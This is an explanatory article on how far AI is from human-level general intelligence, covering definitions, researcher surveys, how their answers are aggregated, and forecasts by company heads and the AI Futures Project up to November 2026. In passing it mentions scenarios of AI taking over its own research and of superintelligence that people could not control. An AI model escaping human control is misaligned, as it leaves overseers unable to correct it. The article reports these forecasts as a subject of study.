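# How far AI is from human-level general intelligence: what experts say, and the case for sudden breakthroughs

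## What does "human-level general intelligence" mean, and how can the distance to it be measured?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks, unlike AI that does one thing well, such as playing chess or transcribing speech. It has been a goal of AI research since the field began in the 1950s. Companies, governments and investors now plan around forecasts of when it will arrive, which people in the field call "timelines". Published forecasts range from a year or two from now to well into the next century.

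Forecasters give different dates partly because they disagree about AI and partly because they have different events in mind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions in current use. It concludes that definitions explain some of the disagreement but far from all of it, because people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, still reach very different dates.

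### The definitions behind the forecasts

The largest surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. Some were asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others were asked about full automation of labour, which is reached when machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both questions exclude work in which being human matters in itself, such as jury service, and both concern what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. They also include physical work, so a machine that can write perfect code but cannot wire a house does not qualify.

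The respondents gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116. The 69-year gap is surprising because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two events should fall close together. Grace and colleagues do not know why the forecasts differ so much. One difference between the questions is that people asked about full automation had first considered particular jobs and tried to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated.

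Authors also define the labels differently. Sarma and colleagues note that in an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, HLMI meant machines that can do most human professions about as well as a typical person. That is a much lower bar than doing every task better and more cheaply. Sarma and colleagues also mistakenly describe full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment, although the survey's wording excludes adoption.

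The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI experts, as well as "superforecasters" (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) defines AGI as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. This excludes jobs such as plumbing, but it compares AI with very good practitioners, and falling short in a single occupation is enough to delay the date.

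Forecasting websites need something that a judge can check, so they use lists of tests. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* sets four for a single system:

- pass a Turing test, in which judges converse with a machine and a person and try to tell them apart, at the level of a contest called the Loebner Silver Prize;
- score 90% on a set of sentences whose pronouns only common sense can resolve;
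- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages;
- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 of its rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

Metaculus later gave the question a humbler title, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020).

A related, harder question concerns the "first general AI system". Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of that question on another forecasting site, requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile judges, assemble a 1:8 scale model Ferrari from written instructions, pass a large exam across many academic subjects, and solve a set of interview-level programming problems. On the exam, the system had to average 90% and score at least 75% in every subject. Longterm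 Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, which reproduces the criteria as of March 2026, includes only the average. A system could now pass the exam despite doing very badly in one subject, so forecasts from different years concern slightly different events.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) mostly replaces the term AGI with narrower milestones. The earliest is the automated coder, which the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. The next is the superhuman AI researcher, which can take over AI research and development completely. Its skill at choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from them, which is what the group calls research taste, must match that of the best human researcher. A later milestone is "top-human-expert-dominating AI"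 (TED-AI), which could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company.

A superhuman AI researcher may be useless at law or accounting. This milestone gets so much attention because of recursive self-improvement, the idea that AI systems could do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the research faster. Mowshowitz (2026) takes this view in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, and sees a short step from an AI that does AI research to one that does everything else. Someone who doubts recursive self-improvement will see the milestone as the automation of one profession.

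### One system, several verdicts

Suppose a company builds a system that writes software and proves theorems better than almost anyone. It also converses well and plays video games. But it has no body, and it cannot learn a job as a new employee does over the first several months, by getting to know the clients, the unwritten rules and its own past mistakes.

| Definition | Does the system meet it? | Reason |
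|---|---|---|
| HLMI; full automation of labour | No | It fails at physical work and at anything that rests on long familiarity |
| Forecasting Research Institute's AGI | No | It beats top programmers, but not an experienced account manager |
| "Weakly general" AI | Probably | The longest of the four tests is 100 hours of a video game |
| "First general" AI | No | It cannot build the model car; nothing in the list tests months of learning |
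| Automated coder | Probably | Coding is what it does best |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Open to dispute | It depends on whether research taste needs long experience on the job |
| TED-AI | Probably not | Three months of preparation would have to stand in for learning at work |

The disputed row matters most for what follows. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thinks it plausible that scaled-up versions of current systems could automate nearly all AI research without learning as people do. Developers could instead retrain such a system often, pool the experience of all its deployed copies and let it keep extensive notes. If he is right, the imagined system counts as a superhuman AI researcher and may help build a successor that does learn as people do. Otherwise, AGI could arrive long after the automated coder.

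Some researchers would not consider this system close to general intelligence. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* contrasts the common view of general intelligence as a broad set of abilities with that of François Chollet, a former Google engineer who counts only the ability to pick up new skills efficiently. By his standard, proving theorems would not make up for the system's weakness at learning new skills efficiently.

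People who share a definition of AGI may still be forecasting different stages. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it spreads into widely used products, and when it measurably affects the economy or national security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 can therefore both be right. Electricity took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing, but software spreads faster, so that figure is a poor guide to AI. Most forecasts in this field are about when a capability will first exist.

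### Years, shares and missing ideas

The simplest way to state the distance is in years, but it is also the least informative about AI itself, because a forecast date depends on everything from the difficulty of the remaining problems to the supply of money and chips. Two people may both say fifteen years, one because she expects steady improvement and the other because he expects a decade of stagnation followed by a discovery.

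Another way to measure the distance is to score AI on a scale that ends at human level. Sarma and colleagues describe one that adapts the tests psychologists use on people. It divides cognition into ten abilities, and 100% represents a well-educated adult. Two OpenAI models that have since been replaced scored 27% (GPT-4, released in March 2023) and 57% (GPT-5, released in August 2025). If scores kept rising at that rate, they would reach 100% early in 2029. But this projection could mislead, because GPT-5's profile was very uneven, with severe gaps in basic areas such as long-term memory. If closing those gaps requires a new method, scores could rise most of the way to 100% and then stall. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, instead compares AI with human skills in nine separate domains, from language to handling objects. This shows where the gaps are but doesn't give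 a single distance.

Grace and colleagues asked researchers what share of the progress to human level their own area had made since they entered it. At a constant pace, a researcher who has seen a fraction *f* of the distance covered in *t* years should expect the rest to take *t* × (1 − *f*)/*f* years, so 40% in ten years leaves fifteen more. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years that the same survey gave for HLMI when it asked for dates directly. However, 60% of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their careers. The projection would be too long if that acceleration continued, or too short if the last part of the distance proved harder.

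The remaining way to measure the distance is to count the ideas still missing. Kokotajlo is impatient with most talk of AI's limits, but he grants that two seem especially plausible, one in learning continually from experience and the other in learning from as little data as people need. He thinks human-level performance on both might be only a few years off, but says he does not know.

His uncertainty is typical, because the number of missing ideas doesn't determine how long it will take to find them. The imagined system might be 90% of the way to human level on some set of tests and lack one idea. Researchers could find that idea next month, if an experiment already running works, or in forty years, if nobody has a promising approach. A different system might lack five things, all of them understood engineering problems, and be finished in three years. So "one breakthrough away" doesn't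 necessarily mean sooner than "ten years away". To estimate a date, a forecaster also has to guess how often researchers find ideas of the right kind, and the estimate usually depends mostly on that guess.

### How to read a forecast

A careful forecast spreads probability over many years, and a single date is only one point on it. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, also of the AI Futures Project, gave a 10% chance that the automated coder would arrive by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. The group has since moved to earlier dates. Lifland's 50% year came five years after his 10% year, but his 90% year was more than fifty years later still. Forecasts of AI often have this long tail because a project can take much longer than planned in many ways, but can only come early by so many years. The 50% year, or median, therefore shouldn't be read as the date the forecaster expects, since Lifland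 gave even odds that the automated coder would arrive after his, possibly decades after.

The probability that the decisive change has happened would rise smoothly over time even if the change itself came as a sudden jump. The AI Futures Project makes this point about its own model, explaining that nobody would know in advance which year the jump would come.

Many forecasts are conditional. The HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", which excludes large wars and collapses, but the question about full automation did not. Mowshowitz would be surprised if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028, provided that nobody acts to slow the work down. The Forecasting Research Institute's median years assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which makes them earlier than unconditional medians would be. If a forecaster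 gives an 80% chance of arrival before 2100 and a median of 2060 on that condition, her chance of AGI by 2060 is half of 80%, or 40%, so her unconditional median is later than 2060.

A group forecast depends partly on how the individual forecasts are combined, commonly by taking the median or the mean. If three forecasters put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 90%, 30% and 15%, the median is 30% and the mean is 45%. Grace and colleagues use the mean. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, the researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers, and the headline forecast is the mean of all the curves. This averaged curve crosses 50% in 2047, which need not be the median respondent's own 50% year. The form of the question also affects the result. Respondents asked for years put HLMI 17 years off, while those asked for probabilities put it 34 years off.

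The spread of a group forecast reflects both each member's uncertainty and the disagreement between members. In mid-2025, the combined forecast for Metaculus' "weakly general AI" question gave a 25% chance of arrival by late December 2025, 50% by May 2027 and 75% by May 2030. The question was still open in July 2026. This is only mild evidence against the forecast, which had given a one-in-four chance of arrival by December 2025.

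### Breakthroughs and ordinary progress

Here, a breakthrough means a new idea or discovery that makes possible something that more effort on existing methods would not have achieved, or would have achieved much later. Ordinary progress is all other progress, including scaling (improving AI with more computing power and data but broadly the same methods) and the small refinements that engineers make each month. Ordinary progress can be very fast and can astonish people, so a surprising advance is not necessarily a breakthrough.

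If the system described earlier learned to hold down a job because its makers trained it on a hundred times more records of office work, that would be ordinary progress. It would be a breakthrough if someone had found a way for it to learn from experience while keeping what it already knew, and no amount of records would have achieved the same result. In practice, the two are hard to tell apart even afterwards, because nobody can observe what would have happened with the other approach.

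A breakthrough also differs from a discontinuity, which is a jump in a measured trend. A discontinuity's size is the number of years of progress, at the earlier rate, that it delivered at once. An important idea may cause no visible jump if engineers need ten years to turn it into a working product. A jump may also happen without a new idea, for example when one company spends far more on a single system than anyone had before.

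## How many years away do surveys of AI researchers put it?

In December 2024, AI researchers gave even odds that high-level machine intelligence would be feasible by 2042, eighteen years away. This is the newest figure from a series of surveys that AI Impacts has run since 2016 with almost the same questions, and the date has moved earlier in every round. The estimate is uncertain, though, because other researchers in the same sample gave 2098 when asked about nearly the same event in different words.

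### The surveys and their dates

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey that 170 people answered in 2012 and 2013. The survey went to four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in two AGI conferences, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the 100 most cited authors in the field. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of HLMI by some time between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. The 72 respondents from the AGI conferences gave the earliest date for a 50% chance, 2040, while the most cited authors gave 2050. People who attend AGI conferences are unlikely to think AGI is impossible, so the overall figure probably leans early. The survey also used a much less demanding definition of HLMI than the AI Impacts surveys did.

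AI Impacts instead surveys people who have recently published at leading research venues, whatever their interest in AGI. In 2016 and 2022 it invited researchers who had published at two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and in 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal. It published the latest round in September 2026, 21 months after collecting the answers. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls this round the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although AI Impacts' 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and 2,052 people replied, of whom 1,580 remained after it removed those invited by mistake.

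| Survey | Respondents | Share who replied | 50% year for HLMI | Years away at the time | 50% year for full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | 31% | around 2040–2050 (easier definition) | about 27–37 | not asked |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 45 | 2136 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 37 | 2164 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
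| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

AI Impacts later revised the 2022 date to 2060, after small changes to its code and data cleaning.

Grace (2022) wrote that the expected wait for human-level AI had shortened by about eight years between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Six of those years had passed in the meantime, so the forecast date had moved only about two years earlier. Over the next fourteen months, as ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared, the date moved more than a decade earlier. The venues added to the 2023 survey don't explain this change, because respondents from the two original conferences gave much the same answers as everyone else.

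Forecasts for particular abilities moved far less. Grace and colleagues asked about the same 32 tasks in 2022 and 2023, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, and the expected date came only one year closer on average. Most of these tasks were already expected within ten years, which left little room for a big drop. But that cannot explain why researchers now expected 15 of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts had asked about in 2016 to take longer than they had predicted then, even though they expected HLMI earlier. So researchers don't seem to work out the HLMI date by adding up progress on particular abilities. They may rely more on a general impression of how fast the field is moving.

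### How thousands of answers become one year

AI Impacts fits a curve called a gamma distribution to each respondent's three points. Each curve starts from zero today, climbs towards 100% and can stretch over a very long time. AI Impacts then takes the mean of all the respondents' probabilities that HLMI will have arrived by each future year. The headline date is the year in which this mean reaches 50%.

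Suppose only two people reply. Ana gives a 10% chance of HLMI within a year and a half, 50% within 10 years and 90% within 33. Ben thinks it will take ten times as long, so he gives a 50% chance within 100 years and 90% within 332. If *t* is the number of years from now, the curve 1 − 2^(−*t*/10) fits Ana's answers and 1 − 2^(−*t*/100) fits Ben's.

| Years from now | Ana | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
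| 10 | 50% | 7% | 28% |
| 26 | 84% | 16% | 50% |
| 55 | 98% | 32% | 65% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 50% | 75% |

The group's date is 26 years away, though neither Ana nor Ben named a 50% year anywhere near that. Ana thinks HLMI will very probably exist well before then, and Ben thinks it very probably won't. The midpoint between their 50% years is 55 years away. The group's date is much closer to Ana's because the average probability reaches 50% when their two probabilities add up to 100%, and Ana's rises so fast that Ben's can still be very low at that point.

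If a third respondent, Carla, gives the same answers as Ben, then two of the three respondents give HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within a century. But the averaged curve crosses 50% after 46 years, when Ben and Carla still put the chance at 27%. A newspaper could then report that experts expect HLMI in 46 years, even though most of them think it probably won't have arrived by then.

The averaging can also push the date later. Some people answer "never", which AI Impacts enters as 100 million years, as Grace and colleagues explain in the preprint of their paper, so these answers add nothing to the average probability for any year of interest. If one respondent in ten answered "never", the other nine would have to reach an average of 56% before the group reached 50%. In the 2016 survey, the median answer for a 50% chance of full automation was 100 years, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human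 Performance?* (2017), while the averaged curve crossed 50% in 2136, about 120 years away. Part of that 20-year difference may come from pooling differently worded questions.

Someone who doesn't know which researcher to trust and wants a probability to plan with should probably still use the mean, although it doesn't show what a typical researcher believes. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting the curves and combining them both require judgement. Three points leave the shape of a curve largely open, especially in the distant years about which the respondent said nothing.

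### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts asks half of its respondents how many years it will be until HLMI is 10%, 50% and 90% likely. It asks the other half how likely HLMI is within 10, 20 and 40 years. In 2023, the first group's answers put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. The two would match if respondents had settled forecasts. Nobody knows which is more accurate, so the headline figure of 24 years pools them with equal weight.

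The same bias appeared in 2016 and 2022, in the same direction. A large sample doesn't remove it. Random errors largely cancel when thousands of answers are averaged, but if a question pushes everyone's answer the same way, the average is off by just as much.

The 17-year difference between the two wordings is larger than the 13-year drop between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, using AI Impacts' revised figure. But wording can't explain the drop, because AI Impacts asked the question both ways in both years. Even the longer of the two 2023 estimates, 34 years, was shorter than the pooled 2022 estimate of 37 years. The change between surveys therefore deserves more trust than the estimate from any one survey.

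### Why full automation comes decades later

The gap between HLMI and full automation is much larger, although the two events should fall close together. Their 50% years were 75 years apart in 2016, about a century in 2022, 69 years in 2023 and 56 years in 2024. AI Impacts assigns the questions at random, so the two groups of respondents are much alike. In 2023, 774 people were asked about full automation and 1,714 about HLMI, far too many for chance to explain the gap.

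Grace and colleagues suggest several possible causes, based partly on interviews in which they tested the questions. One is that people may picture physical work when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks. The respondents' own examples fit this explanation poorly. Asked to name a job that would be among the last to be automated, many of the AI researchers seem to have thought of work similar to their own. Computer and mathematical work was the most common category, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77, healthcare with 56, management with 49, and arts and media with 39. Building trades were not in the top five.

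Some respondents may have overlooked the instruction to ignore adoption and estimated when employers would have handed every job to machines. That would take longer, especially for doctors and managers, whose jobs laws and customers might protect for decades. Others may have allowed for a war or a collapse of science, which only the HLMI question excluded. This could explain some of the delay, but it could explain most of a 69-year gap only if respondents thought such a breakdown very likely.

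Naming particular jobs may also have changed how people thought. A researcher who has just imagined a machine replacing a surgeon may notice obstacles they would miss when asked about "every task", which would make 2098 the more considered answer. But thinking about the hardest job can also lead people to give too much weight to one vivid difficulty, in which case 2042 may be closer to what they believe about AI as a whole. The surveys don't show which explanation is right.

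Headlines almost always use the HLMI date. Grace said in 2022 that her aggregate was biased because it left out the answers about full automation. The survey that produced the 2042 date also produced 2098, and which date you get depends on how the question is worded.

The 2023 answers contain a smaller oddity of the same kind. Researchers gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems (a short list of famous questions with a million-dollar prize for each), within 27 years. They gave HLMI, which covers every task, a 50% chance within 24 years. The two forecasts do not strictly contradict each other, since a machine could outdo people at everything and still fail at a problem that no person has solved. But it is strange to expect AI to surpass people at every task, including mathematics, before it solves one of these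 problems.

### Who replied, and when

In 2023, 15% of the researchers AI Impacts could reach took its survey, and in 2024, 10% did. A low response rate skews the results only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. Sarma and colleagues warn that expert surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve.

AI Impacts has tried to limit and measure the bias that comes from who chooses to reply. In 2023 it first tried the survey on a tenth of its addresses, offering $50 to half of them and nothing to the others. The paid group replied much more often, so it then offered everyone the money. The invitations described the topic only vaguely, as the future of AI progress. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, compares those who replied with those who did not. Women replied at about two-thirds of the average rate. People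 who took their first degree in Asia replied at 84% of the average rate, and they expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the other respondents. Correcting for this would bring the date forward by only about a year, even if half of the people invited had studied in Asia.

Such comparisons can only check traits that AI Impacts was able to look up, such as sex and place of study. They can't rule out that people with strong views about the future of AI were more likely to answer. But only 7.6% of respondents in 2023 said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive, so enthusiasts evidently did not dominate the sample. This also means that the headline date comes mostly from people who know a lot about building AI but have given the question limited attention.

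Researchers at the leading AI companies are a more serious omission. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks they are probably underrepresented in the latest survey, because their employers publish less and less at the venues it recruits from. Including more of them would probably make the survey more representative of the field. It would not necessarily make the average more accurate, because although these researchers see new systems before anyone else does, they also work for businesses that profit from high expectations.

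The answers were also old when they appeared. The respondents gave them in December 2024, eight months before OpenAI released GPT-5, and the forecast date had moved five years earlier over the preceding fourteen months. Researchers asked today might well give a date earlier than 2042, but it would be wrong to predict their answer by extrapolating that trend. If the trend were that predictable, sensible forecasters would already have adopted the date it leads to.

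### A panel that answers more than once

The Forecasting Research Institute asks a smaller, standing panel new questions every few months. Its report *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the April and May 2026 round. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

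Without that assumption, the dates would be later. If an expert gives an 80% chance of arrival before 2100, their overall forecast reaches 50% only when their conditional forecast reaches 62.5%, some time after 2050. This calculation is only rough for the panel as a whole, because the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other.

The experts were also predicting the panel's opinion, so the institute doesn't need to find a judge for a question as contested as AGI. Such forecasts are easy to misread. The institute's report on the panel's first results presented 23% as the probability that AI would progress rapidly by 2030, when the average expert had expected 23% of the panellists to say that a rapid scenario matched events best. Someone certain that most of the panel would reject the rapid scenario could still give that answer. The institute corrected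 the wording after a reader criticised the report, according to the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The 80% for AGI is a probability, but it concerns what most of the panel will accept, and they might take years to agree about a system that already exists.

The panel's date looks late compared with the AI Impacts survey's. Its members answered more than a year later, after further progress, and their definition of AGI leaves out physical work, which HLMI includes. Both differences should have produced a date earlier than 2042. Requiring AI to beat a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation may have made the date later, but HLMI is also very demanding. Most likely the two groups differ, or the questions led them to think about the problem differently.

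The superforecasters again gave an earlier date than the experts on a nearer and more concrete question. The institute asked when an AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person at least eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. So the expert panel's later AGI dates are not the result of trained forecasters being more cautious than specialists.

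### Working from progress so far

AI Impacts' extrapolation from past progress resembles an informal poll by the economist Robin Hanson in the 2010s. When he met experienced AI researchers, he asked how far their own subfield had moved towards human-level ability over the previous twenty years. A typical answer was 5 to 10% of the way, and most had noticed no acceleration. At that pace, the rest would take another 180 to 380 years.

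The same method gave a median of 19 years in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, at most a ninth of the estimate from Hanson's poll. Hanson's was only a casual poll of people he happened to meet, but the two groups were also considering very different periods. Hanson asked about two decades, much of which came before the current boom. The median respondent to AI Impacts had worked in their area for five years, nearly all of them good years for the field. A researcher with five years' experience who arrives at 19 more must think the area covered about a fifth of the distance in those five years, roughly ten times the pace that Hanson's contacts reported.

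Extrapolation therefore leaves people disagreeing about which rate of progress to assume. The projected date is in the 2040s if the recent pace continues, but centuries away if that pace was luck and progress returns to its older average. Asking about subfields has a further weakness, since AI could reach human level in vision, translation and planning separately and still be unable to combine them as a person does at work.

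### Is there a consensus?

Most of the group dates for HLMI and AGI fall between 2040 and 2050, but this agreement is partly a coincidence. Müller and Bostrom's respondents were predicting an easier event and made their predictions much earlier, while the Forecasting Research Institute's date assumes that AGI arrives this century.

Respondents within each sample disagree widely. Grace and colleagues report a wide range of views on almost every question. The statistical margin around their average shrank between 2022 and 2023, but they attribute this to a larger sample, not to growing agreement. Sarma and colleagues report that in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, a quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave 30% or less. That question has a clear answer and a fairly near date, so vague definitions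 can't explain the spread.

Researchers disagree even about whether AGI is still in the future. The news outlet Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in a survey from October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22% said AGI already exists, 24% expected it within two years, and 4% said nobody can build it. These percentages are rough because the sample is small.

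Researchers seem to underestimate how much they differ. When AI Impacts asked respondents in 2023 how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive, 44% said not much, 46% said a moderate amount and only 10% said a lot.

It is fair to say that AI researchers agree human-level AI is possible, and probably also that they agree it is more likely than not this century, but they don't agree on a date. A researcher picked at random might say five years or a hundred, and the average answer to AI Impacts' question about tasks currently falls in the early 2040s.

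## Who gives earlier dates, and whose forecasts have held up?

The heads of the leading AI companies and several of the best-known professional AI forecasters expect human-level AI well before the early 2040s. In November 2026 some of them brought their dates forward to 2027. Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress, and which error they made depended a lot on the kind of thing they were predicting.

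### Company heads and forecasting sites

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gives some of the earliest dates. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) he wrote that "powerful AI" could come as early as 2026, and in March 2025 his company told the US government to expect it in late 2026 or early 2027, which is now only months away. He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and can work alone on tasks that take days or weeks. It doesn't need a body, so it could exist long before HLMI. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research gave the company some credit for making a prediction, but wanted a more precise one and argued that the prediction would probably turn out wrong.

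Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is more cautious. At Davos in January 2026 he gave a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade. He defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities people have, including coming up with new scientific ideas. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that early forms of superintelligence (AI much better than the best people at nearly everything) might be only a couple of years off. He added that by the end of 2028 data centres might hold more of the world's intellectual capacity than people do. That last forecast will be hard to check because nobody knows how to measure the world's intellectual capacity.

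Metaculus pools the forecasts of anyone who signs up. In late July 2026, its median was August 2028 for the "weakly general" system and October 2032 for the "first general" system, which must build a model car. The "weakly general" date has moved back by more than a year since mid-2025, so the expected wait is now slightly longer. Some of the delay may have nothing to do with AI, because the question can't close until someone runs the right kind of Turing test.

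### The AI Futures Project moves later, then earlier

The AI Futures Project became well known in April 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027 and soon far surpasses people. Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's co-authors, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median, the year by which he thought this had a 50% chance of happening, had slipped to 2028 while the group was working. Kokotajlo still considered 2027 the single most likely year. The most likely year can come before the median because AI forecasts have long tails, with some probability spread over many later years. A forecaster might give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still not reach a total of 50% until 2030.

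In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its model with one that put the full automation of coding three to five years later. The group said this was largely because the new model assumed that AI would speed up AI research less before that point. The press treated the change as a retreat. Qubit's *Nem fejlődik elég gyorsan az AI, halasztani kell a világvégét* (2026), a Hungarian news report, said Kokotajlo expected AI to improve itself in the early 2030s at the earliest and superintelligence in 2034. "At the earliest" looks like a misreading of a median, since his 50% year for the automated coder was 2029. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of the AI companies, declared that AGI was not coming in 2027 and counted Kokotajlo among those who no longer expected it this decade.

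The forecasts soon moved earlier again. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* moved the dates slightly further forward, to earlier than in April. Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest in the group, then gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would exist before 2029.

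The forecasts changed sharply on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected the superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows the work down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that TED-AI, which they describe here as AI that can automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028. Their main reason was *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues worked out that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%.

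They then estimated a new date in several ways. Extending recent gains in AI's research taste in a straight line gives a superhuman AI researcher in the second half of 2027. Workers' own reports of how much AI adds to their output give mid-2028 if the trend continues exponentially, and Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated give late 2027. None of these three methods accounts for automation speeding up progress further. The group also returned to its own model and kept only the simulated futures that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026. The median of those was February 2027, and it moved later when they also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2-fold in May.

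The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them rely on METR's estimate or on what Anthropic and its staff report. Filtering the model is the right way to learn from a surprise only if the model is basically sound and an unlikely event happened to occur. When a model gives an event less than 4% and the event happens, the model may be wrong, in which case the few simulated futures that pass the filter are no more trustworthy than the ones it removes. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but couldn't reach a firm conclusion.

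The group's estimate of how much AI already speeds up AI research contributed to both of its big changes to its dates. A low estimate helped push the dates back in December 2025, and a high one brought them forward in November 2026. METR would not be surprised if the true overall acceleration at Anthropic were anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold, and a figure near the bottom of that range would undo much of the November change.

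According to the title of the November post, the "intelligence explosion" (the runaway progress that might follow once AI does AI research) will happen in 2027 after all. But in a discussion published on 27 November, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo said that full automation of AI research in 2027 was only slightly more likely than not, and that it might instead come in 2028 or 2029.

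### Who else moved in November, and who did not

Paul Christiano used to lead AI safety work at the US government's AI institute and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Speaking for himself in an interview, he gave roughly a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). By superintelligence he meant systems so much better than people at almost everything that people would have little chance of competing with them or controlling them. In lectures the same month, he argued that much faster progress was likely within a year or two (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). His one-in-three estimate is not a median, so he could still think superintelligence will probably take much longer. But if the chance stayed at a third in each following year, the cumulative chance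 would pass 50% before the end of the second year.

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed him, has changed his mind. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By mid-November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expected AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thought it plausible in 2027. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he still calls the idea that present systems can do most jobs totally wrong, having argued for a year and a half that they lack basic abilities to learn. But he now expects AI to become good enough at AI research to remove such limits.

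Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are treating superintelligence in 2027 as the default. His forecast is very close to Kokotajlo's, although Kokotajlo thinks it will probably happen that year. Mowshowitz was less surprised by METR's report than by other people's surprise at it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he points out that METR's own team had not expected much acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The companies, however, had been describing a faster pace for months.

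These forecasters did not reach their new dates independently. The AI Futures Project and Patel both cite METR. If METR's estimate is wrong, most of the November forecasts are wrong too. In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström (2026) says Christiano's interview reinforced his own move towards earlier dates. The magazine Mother Jones describes the people involved as a small world, in which Christiano is married to Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR. It also reports that most of this community still thinks the most extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

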